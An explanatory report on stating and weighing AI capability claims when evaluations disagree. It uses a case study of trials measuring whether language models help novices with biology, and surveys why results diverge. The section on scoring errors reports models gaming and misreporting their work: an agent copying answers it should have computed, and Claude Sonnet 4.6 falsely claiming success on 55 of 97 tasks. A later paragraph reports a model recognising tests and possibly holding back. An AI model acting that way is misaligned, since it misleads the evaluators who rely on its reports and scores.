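# Reporting AI capability evaluations whose results conflict or settle nothing

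## What does a capability claim say, and what counts as evidence for or against it?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers also run human trials, in which some people do a task with the system and others do it without, and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try by hand to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Developers publish scores when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of systemic risk. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) notes that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to learn whether a system is safe to deploy, while the organisations that adopt it want to know whether it can automate a particular job.

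Results about a single model can seem to disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that introduced the model of that name in September 2026, reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a selection from GPQA's 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a rival model, reported a score of 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index. That index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents (systems that work through many steps with tools) complete to the standard of a human professional.

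Suppose a minister asks whether GPT-6 Astra can do expert work. The model failed four in five freelance projects, finished the rest, and got a near-perfect score in science. These results are compatible because they concern different tasks, but "expert work" covers both, so a plain "yes" or "no" would leave out some of the evidence.

A properly stated capability claim has the form "this model can do this kind of task to this standard under these conditions." An evaluation is any test that yields evidence about such a claim. Ground truth is whether the model can actually do the task, as distinct from what the evidence so far suggests.

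### The parts of a claim

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks evaluations down into the system and its version, the settings and tools around it, the task, the criteria for a good answer, the metric and the baseline. A capability claim has to specify much the same things, plus a date. Here is "GPT-6 Astra can do professional work" with those details filled in.

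| Part of the claim | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI released it in September 2026 |
| Tools and effort | working as an agent, at its highest available effort |
| Task | freelance projects of the kind in the Remote Labor Index |
| Standard | success on at least half of the projects |
| Comparator | a human professional's work on the same project |
| Date | November 2026 |

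The score of 20.8% contradicts this claim, but it would support the claim if the standard were lowered to one project in ten. The evaluation does not supply the standard, so a vague claim leaves the reader to guess it. For dangerous abilities, the standard, whether a number or a description, is tied to a policy. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and the company judged that GPT-6 Astra meets it.

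Even a model's name can be ambiguous. Anthropic built safeguards into Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, that flag some prompts. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a flagged prompt sent through the programming interface produced a refusal, and the tester could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers tried to score Fable 5 alone, and others scored the whole arrangement, including refusals and substitutions. Both are reasonable things to measure, but anyone making a claim about "Fable 5" needs to specify which one they measured.

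The row for tools and effort matters most in practice. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a capability claim that doesn't specify its elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, in which changing the elicitation affected results on some agent tasks far more than changing the model version did. Elicitation also complicates comparisons over time on the Remote Labor Index. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the top rate rises from 4.17% to 15.8%, but the newer models also had stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools. Those two figures alone don't show how much of the gain came from the models.

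### One score, several claims

A fully specified claim can still go beyond its evidence. Anka Reuel of Stanford gives an example in a talk, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025). Anthropic had offered an 87% GPQA score as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning" in one of its models. From that score, a reader might conclude that the model reasons at graduate level, that it can write a research paper, or that it can help with school homework, which are very different claims.

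*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper by Olawale Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, offers a method for sorting such cases. It borrows from psychometrics, the science of testing people, the idea that validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a test and not to the test alone. The method begins with the object of the claim. Some objects are criteria, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on science questions. Others are constructs, such as reasoning, which a tester can reach only through proxies. The evaluator then checks five kinds of validity:

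- content: whether the test covers the relevant material;
- criterion: whether the score predicts, or agrees with, some outside standard;
- construct: whether the test captures the abstract ability and not something nearby, such as memory;
- external: whether the result carries over to other settings;
- consequential: whether decisions that rest on the score turn out as intended.

The paper applies this to GPQA accuracy and three claims of increasing breadth.

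| Claim about AI models | Content | Criterion | Construct | External | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences accurately | reasonable | reasonable | reasonable | reasonable | caution |
| They answer graduate-level questions in specialised scientific fields accurately | caution | caution | caution | caution | caution |
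| They have general reasoning abilities | caution | insufficient | insufficient | insufficient | caution |

GPQA supports the narrow claim well because specialists wrote the questions and the scores separate experts from non-experts. Experts got 65% right, while skilled non-experts with web access and more than half an hour per question got 34%. GPQA does not support the claim about reasoning, because it does not separate reasoning from recall, it covers only three sciences, and the raters found no evidence linking its scores to results on dedicated reasoning tests. The raters call their ratings subjective and base them only on what the GPQA paper reports, so another team might change one or two. The ratings would probably still decline from the top of the table to the bottom.

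GPQA scores have risen a great deal since 2025. A system built on GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and OpenAI reports 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The higher score strengthens the narrow claim but does not narrow the gap between multiple-choice science and general reasoning, because that gap comes from what the questions cover. Evidence for GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has to come from other tests. One good one is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, where OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier.

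*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) uses a short quiz to show why a test's format matters. It asks the reader to name the capital of Laos, then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both answers are evidence of what the reader knows about geography, but they are different kinds of evidence. Batalis, a biochemist, sees the same gap in biology, where a model's ability to spot errors planted in published protocols doesn't show that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

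### Successes and failures

A success is stronger evidence about what a model can do than a failure is. If a model solves a hard problem without help and without having seen the answer, it can solve that problem, and later failures don't change this. A failure shows only that the model did not solve the problem under that elicitation. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not a diagnosis, because a slip in generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in the answer-reading software can each cause one. More generally, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues, behavioural tests set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound unless the model cooperates.

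A model that fails a task once may still be able to solve it. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out the logic of a program without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. A tester who stopped after one attempt would have recorded 12% of the tasks as failures, though the model could solve nearly all of them.

A success doesn't always show capability, though, because the model may have guessed the answer or seen it in training. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Concern about training exposure led OpenAI to supplement ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a new set built from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may also be harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. Still,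 the 39.0% is better evidence than the 100% that the model can write such attacks at all.

One sound success shows that a model can do a task, and a failure doesn't show that it can't, but failures do count against a claim that it does the task reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measures this difference with a ceiling, the share of tasks a model solves at least once, and a floor, the share it solves on every attempt. In its example, a model attempts ten tasks four times each. If it solves nine of them every time, its ceiling and floor are both 90%. If it solves each of those nine on only some attempts, its ceiling is still 90% but its floor is zero. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. One sound success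 refutes a claim of complete absence, but a claim of robust presence needs a success rate, which every failure lowers.

### Reading a difference

Most evaluations yield rates, and rates are noisy. Reuel reports that almost all the benchmarks her team examined give no way to tell signal from noise. An invented trial shows what the tools for telling them apart do. A hundred people try to repair a faulty spreadsheet, fifty with a language model and fifty with only a search engine. Fifteen succeed with the model (30%) and ten with the search engine (20%). The uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with other resources, is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5.

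The 95% confidence interval, which indicates how far chance could have moved that figure, runs from −7 to +27 points. If the trial were repeated many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value about 95% of the time. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 25% of the time. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant only if that probability is below 5%, so this one is not.

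A credible interval comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst states beliefs before the trial and updates them on the data. An analyst who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gets a 95% credible interval of about −7 to +26 points, and can say that the true uplift has a 95% probability of lying inside it. The same calculation gives a probability of about 87% that the model helps at all. A result can therefore be "not significant" even when there is fairly strong reason to think the effect is real.

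A trial can miss a real effect if its power is low. Power is the probability that a trial will reach statistical significance if an effect of a given size exists. If a model raised people's success rate from 20% to 30%, a trial with fifty people in each group would have about a one in five chance of detecting the increase. Raising that chance to four in five would take nearly 300 people in each group.

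"No significant effect" is therefore a poor guide to whether there is no effect. The small trial is compatible with a model that slightly lowers the success rate and with one that more than doubles it. A trial with 2,000 people in each group and success rates of 20.5% and 20.0% would also find no significant effect, but its interval would run only from −2 to +3 points. If gains below five points don't matter, the large trial is evidence that the model makes no difference that matters. A report that prints only "no significant effect" for both trials leaves out their most useful result, which is the range of effects each one is compatible with.

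Neither trial would show that the people themselves had become better at spreadsheets. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores without improving the human skill the scores are supposed to reflect. Whether that matters depends on the claim.

### Four verdicts

A verdict is a report's summary of the evidence on one claim. For example, a report might assess the claim that the language model raises success at spreadsheet repair by at least five points. The verdict is "supported" if the evidence clearly favours the claim, as an interval from +13 to +27 would, and "contradicted" if the evidence is clearly against it, as in the large trial. It is "conflicting" if one sound study supports the claim and another contradicts it. The studies from 2025 and 2026 of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology may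 be a real example of this. The verdict is "unsettled" if no evidence is decisive either way, as it would be if the trial of a hundred people were the only evidence.

All four words describe the evidence, not the model. A claim does not become half true when studies disagree. A new trial can turn an unsettled claim into a supported one without any change in the model, and a supported claim may still be false. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly takes three of the validity checks from *Measurement to Meaning* and calls a claim speculative if its evidence falls short on any of them, however alarming or reassuring the claim may be.

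Whether results conflict or leave a claim unsettled can depend on the coding rule, which determines whether a numerical result counts for the claim, against it or neither. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 74.1% to 72.7%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of models, reports that Astra scored lower, by 68% to 72%. If any lead counts as evidence, these results conflict over which model does better. But if the benchmark had 300 tasks and each model's run were independent of the other's, chance alone could shift the gap by about seven points in either direction. Both leads are smaller than that, so if only a lead larger than the noise counts, the question is unsettled. Evaluators need to choose the rule before they see the scores.

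## What does a real conflict between evaluations look like?

Governments and AI companies worry that a language model could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. Researchers can't safely test that, so they test parts of it. They ask models virology questions, give novices biology problems to solve at a computer with and without a model, and watch novices attempt low-risk laboratory work. In 2025 and 2026, these evaluations produced evidence both for and against the claim that language models help novices do dangerous biology.

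The claim is too vague to test. It doesn't specify a model, task or standard of success, and each research team filled in those details differently.

### Novices at a computer

The first evidence for the claim came from models working alone. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of hard troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on such questions, even though the experts answered in their own specialties, according to a post by Luca Righetti for METR (2026). *ABC-Bench* (2026) covers longer tasks that need both biology and software skills. Leading models match or exceed experts on it, and one OpenAI model wrote and ran a working protocol on a laboratory robot. The scores exclude tasks that a model refused, so they measure ability better than they measure what an ordinary user would get.

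These results don't show that a novice could use what the models know. Two earlier studies with people found little benefit from using a model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet in planning a biological threat. In an exercise at RAND, a research institute, attack plans written with a model showed no statistically significant gain in viability over plans written without one.

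Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much more. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They recruited 57 biology novices and gave them problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long task, either with or without models. Everyone could search the internet, but participants could use language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, only in the treatment condition.

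The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds compare successes with failures, so someone who is right 5% of the time has odds of 1 to 19. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which multiplied the odds by about four and accuracy by about three and a half. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure as "4.16 times more accurate" without explaining that it is an odds ratio. The gain is large on either measure, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

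Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3% and experts 31.0%. The exception was a molecular biology test, where novices with models scored 25.3% and experts 32.5%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time, so the comparison probably favors the novices.

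Models didn't help on a long virology task, where novices with models scored 53.4% and novices without them 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. They had also given both groups the key published paper for the task, and they suspect this left the models with less to add. If so, part of the benefit on other benchmarks came from help finding information, which a determined novice could sometimes find without a model.

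Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' 25.3%, so the novices were not making full use of the models. Safeguards don't seem to explain this, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

These results strongly support a claim about computer-based biology. Extending the claim to dangerous biology assumes that better answers lead to better laboratory work, which Zhang and colleagues call an urgent open question.

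### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, had run a trial on that question in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The team then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

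Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out their own methods without instruction. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each participant belonged to. Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Registration stops researchers from picking the most striking of many results afterwards and presenting it as the main finding.

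Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the models gave no detectable advantage.

But only nine people in the trial succeeded, and two more successes in the model group would have put that group ahead. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

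How much the trial rules out depends on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or in percentage points. The interval for the ratio includes a more than twofold increase in a novice's chance of finishing. The interval in percentage points, calculated from the same counts, runs from roughly −10 to +7, so a gain of 15 points would fit the data poorly. The two intervals are compatible because the chance of finishing was so small. A rise from 4% to 9% more than doubles the chance but adds only five points.

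### One trial, several headlines

The trial produced other results, and several of them favour the models. An editor could choose a different headline for each.

| Result from the trial | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | AI gives novices no edge in the lab |
| Success on each of the five tasks | higher on four | higher on one | varies | Novices with AI do better on most lab tasks |
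| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | Two in three novices succeed at cell culture with AI |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | AI significantly improves a lab skill |
| Estimated effect on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | AI makes novices 40% more successful |

Quantum Zeitgeist ran a headline much like the third one, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, which gives the success rate with models but omits the 55% that novices achieved without them.

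The model group led on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Apart from cell culture, the gaps were small: 82% against 78% for basic pipetting, 18% against 12% for virus production, and 10% against 7% for RNA measurement. The model group trailed in cloning, with 16% against 18%. If the models made no difference and each task were a coin toss, the model group would lead on at least four tasks almost one time in five.

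The only significant difference in task success comes from a per-protocol analysis, which counts only the people who followed the study plan. Here, those were the 64 in each group who attended nearly every session or finished early. This better reflects what a committed person could do, which matters if the worry is about someone determined to cause harm. But people choose whether to keep attending, so the two groups may no longer be as comparable as random assignment made them. Almost equal numbers were excluded from the two groups, 13 and 12, which is reassuring.

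The P value, the probability that chance alone would produce a lead at least this large, was 0.025. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks, which made it more likely that one would look significant by luck. A strict correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125. But in the analysis of everyone in the trial, participants also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner with models, so the benefit on this task is probably real.

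The estimate of 1.42 comes from a post hoc analysis. The researchers designed it after they knew the results, because so few people had completed the harder tasks. Their statistical model pools all five tasks, so tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. It gives a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of 85.5% that models help on a typical task. (The upper limit matches that of the main result only by coincidence.) The approach is reasonable, but the answer depends on how well success at one task predicts success at another. For completion of the three core tasks, the raw ratio was 0.79, which favours the internet group, while the pooled estimate for the same people and outcome was 1.32, which favours the models.

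Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and found the model group ahead at 21. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who drop out early cannot reach the later steps, so an early lead tends to carry through. Still, an analysis of how far people progressed gave an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task. Someone who got further in eight weeks might have finished in twelve, though the trial can't show that.

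The main outcome is the fairest test because the team chose it in advance, but it is also the least informative because so few people succeeded. The other results are more informative, but they leave the researchers more freedom to choose. Together, they suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices a small benefit, mostly with getting started and with cell culture. Hong and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

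### Other laboratory results

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a three-day task. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. This result favours ChatGPT, but a lead at least this large would occur about one time in four even if ChatGPT made no difference.

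The paper reports that after a second attempt, four of five participants had succeeded with ChatGPT and three of five without. But it describes only two successes in the control group, one on the first attempt and one on the second. Experts also stepped in when participants were stuck, so the study didn't measure what a novice could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results consistent with uplift and say the study was too small to reach statistical significance. They doubt that significance is the right goal for studies like this and would rather see detailed records of where people get stuck and how the AI helps them.

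The UK's AI Security Institute reports larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, it found that models make non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. Writing a protocol is still planning, so this agrees with Zhang and colleagues more than it contradicts Hong and colleagues. The institute also found that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", meaning tasks in a physical laboratory. That finding alone doesn't show uplift, which requires a comparison with novices who don't have a model. In Active Site's trial, four novices completed the core tasks with a model and five completed them without one, so reporting only the first number would have been misleading.

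### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main outcome before they knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
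|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the other two groups'. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest from the result. Most forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do alone and how much models would help them. The evidence for the second mistake depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or a difference. Across all 77 forecasters, the median forecasts imply that models would multiply success by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for the ratio. They also imply a gain of 15 percentage points, which fits the data badly.

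The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the trial's results, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a modest change, which seems about right for a trial with nine successes. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then, which may have contributed. Nor does the change reflect only their views about AI, since learning that novices struggle by themselves could also lower the estimate. Initially, a quarter of the forecasters had given estimates of 0.005% or below, and another quarter 1% or above. The trial could do little to settle a disagreement of that size, which probably depends mostly on things it did not test, such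 as how many people want to cause an outbreak.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

There are two main explanations for why models helped so much at a computer and so little in the laboratory. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and can't easily get from text. The other is that the models of 2025 gave novices bad advice. Better models will help novices if the main barrier is bad advice, but may not help them much if it is hands-on skill.

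Active Site's trial seemed to support the first explanation, especially in the cloning task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set, which they could do entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues judged that 56 of them had chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so most failures appeared to have happened at the bench.

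Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that this was largely an effect of how the researchers counted. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and carried out the reanalysis with RAND. Many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were correct. Their laboratory notebooks showed which components they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong combination, and four more had the right components but the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked.

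| People with models in the cloning task | First count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Failed despite a workable plan | 44 | 17 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

In the first count, four people failed at planning and 44 at the bench. In the reanalysis, which involved no new experiment, 31 failed at planning and 17 at the bench. There were 12 successes in both counts, but the main point of failure changed from the bench to planning.

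The reanalysis weakens the hands-on explanation but doesn't refute it. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill matters. Some of the 31 with a bad plan would have failed at the bench even with a workable one. The people who planned correctly may also have been more capable than the rest, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues say that the bench success rate could be "as high as" 41%.

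If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the cloning task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group, and it would have given the model group a clear lead on the one task where it trailed. This rough estimate is optimistic, and it doesn't account for planning mistakes that the internet group may also have made.

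The transcripts support the view that the models caused many of the planning mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models struggled with the same task. But the reanalysis examines only one task closely, so it can't show how much bad advice mattered in the rest of the trial.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that 2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is evidence about the models' advice, and novices don't always use good advice well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices often got less information from the best models than the models could provide. A model that handles bad prompts should narrow that gap, though, so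 the improvement matters most for the people who were worst at using models in 2025.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so lack of experience is a weak protection. Active Site's trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices in the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it seemed to depend on skills people usually learn from a mentor. But only 12% of that group succeeded at virus production. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work still has advantages over reading about it.

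These three publications come from overlapping teams, so they deserve less weight than three from separate teams would. Jia and colleagues write for SecureBio, Mak is also an author of the reanalysis, and the study by Zhang and colleagues has several SecureBio authors. The overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, and others could check the notebooks behind the reanalysis.

### Newer trials

The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with current models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) instead describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either Beam, the company's own model, or Kimi K3, a rival. Beam users scored lower. Reflection can use the trial to judge whether releasing Beam adds to existing risk, but not whether either model helps more than the internet. The trial also had no laboratory component, and Reflection says its wet-lab trials are at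 an early stage.

Laboratory trials are slow. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and setting it up took four people more than a year, according to Righetti, one of its senior authors. It cost $1.9 million. Righetti wants trials like it about every six months and says the shortage of people who can run them is a bigger obstacle than money.

A repeat at the same size might also settle very little. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters what it would find, and the median forecast was that 7% of novices would complete the core tasks with models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters answered before the reanalysis came out, so they may now expect higher shares. If about 6.6% of novices still succeed without models, a trial with 76 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting the models' effect only if more than 20% of the model group succeeded.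 To have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to the 11% forecast for 2030, it would need about 650 people in each group.

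## Why do evaluations of the same capability disagree?

Evaluations of the same capability disagree for six common reasons, several of which have little to do with the model. The table lists them in the order an evaluator should check them. Faults within a single result come first because a faulty score can create a disagreement by itself.

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Scoring error | Does the grader give the same mark when it runs again on the saved work? |
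| Elicitation | Did both tests use the same tools, settings and effort? |
| Selection | Which people or tasks are missing from the study, and why? |
| Different tasks under one name | Do the results still differ within one type of task? |
| Too few observations | Does the difference survive repeated runs? |
| Age | Which model version did each test use, and when? |

### Scoring errors

Many benchmarks use a program to grade a model's work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues tested how far such grades can be trusted. They had five AI agents attempt 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs, then reran each task's grading program on the work the agents had saved. The graders for 11 tasks would not run offline, which left 97 tasks.

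For each agent, between 35 and 47 of the 97 results were counted as "contradictions", but most of these aren't errors. The benchmark gives partial credit and the re-check accepts only complete passes, so partly finished work always counts as a contradiction. The mismatches that matter are passes that became failures and failures that became passes.

| Agent | Recorded passes | Passes that became failures | Failures that became passes | Passes after correction |
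|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 22 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18 | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

The last column is calculated from the other three and includes one Opus 5 pass that the re-check couldn't confirm. Muse Spark 1.2 had seven more recorded passes than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but one fewer after correction. Anyone who compared the two by recorded passes would have reported a difference in capability that came from the marking. The errors mostly raised scores. About a third of the recorded passes (36 of 102) became failures after correction, but only 8 of 216 recorded failures became passes.

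The second mark could be the wrong one. The graders gave the same verdict each time they were rerun on the same work, which shows that they are consistent but not that they are correct. Where the two marks differ, someone has to check the file.

Running the grader again won't catch a pass that the agent didn't earn. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks both times, but it had copied an answer from the prompt that it was supposed to compute. Sediqin and colleagues traced where the answers came from and found no computation behind 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes, against 1 of 22 for Opus 5. Their tracing can also miss such passes. When they planted answers in runs that had looked clean, it caught 36 of 38 that had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 that a program had written.

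An agent's own report of its work is worse evidence than either marking. Sonnet 4.6 falsely reported success on 55 of the 97 tasks, so a tester who believed its reports would disagree with the grader on more than half of them.

### Elicitation

If both scores are right, the next thing to check is whether the setups differed. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, and its score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, verified two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted setup also cost a sixth as much to run. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both scores in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

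Evaluations of the same capability disagree mainly because they differ in what the model can remember. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI's engineers, describes one such case. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and its attempts looked oddly unintelligent. The test software was deleting the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play grew too long, the software also dropped the oldest moves. The engineers turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises a long history instead of cutting it. The score on the benchmark's public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

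OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize has since measured the gap itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for that model in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. When ARC Prize varied how much reasoning the model could do, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup but never fell below 96.7% in the adapted one. Two testers who each used a different setup would therefore disagree about how much reasoning effort matters for this benchmark.

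The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the effect of the harness, the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with much the same settings. The harness explains the rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, but the newer model explains most of the rise from 38.3% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they have different uses. The standard setup treats every company's model alike, so its score is better for comparing companies. The 100% score is better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, especially if the ability is dangerous, because the standard setup hides part of the ability.

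Fixing the settings won't always bring out a model's best performance, because a model that recognises a test may hold back. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Selection

Studies with human participants can also give skewed results because of who takes part and which tasks they bring. METR's two studies of programmers are the clearest example.

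In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who worked regularly on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

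METR began a second study in August 2025, with newer tools. It brought back 10 of the original programmers, added 47 new ones and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates for both studies:

| Study | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
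| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

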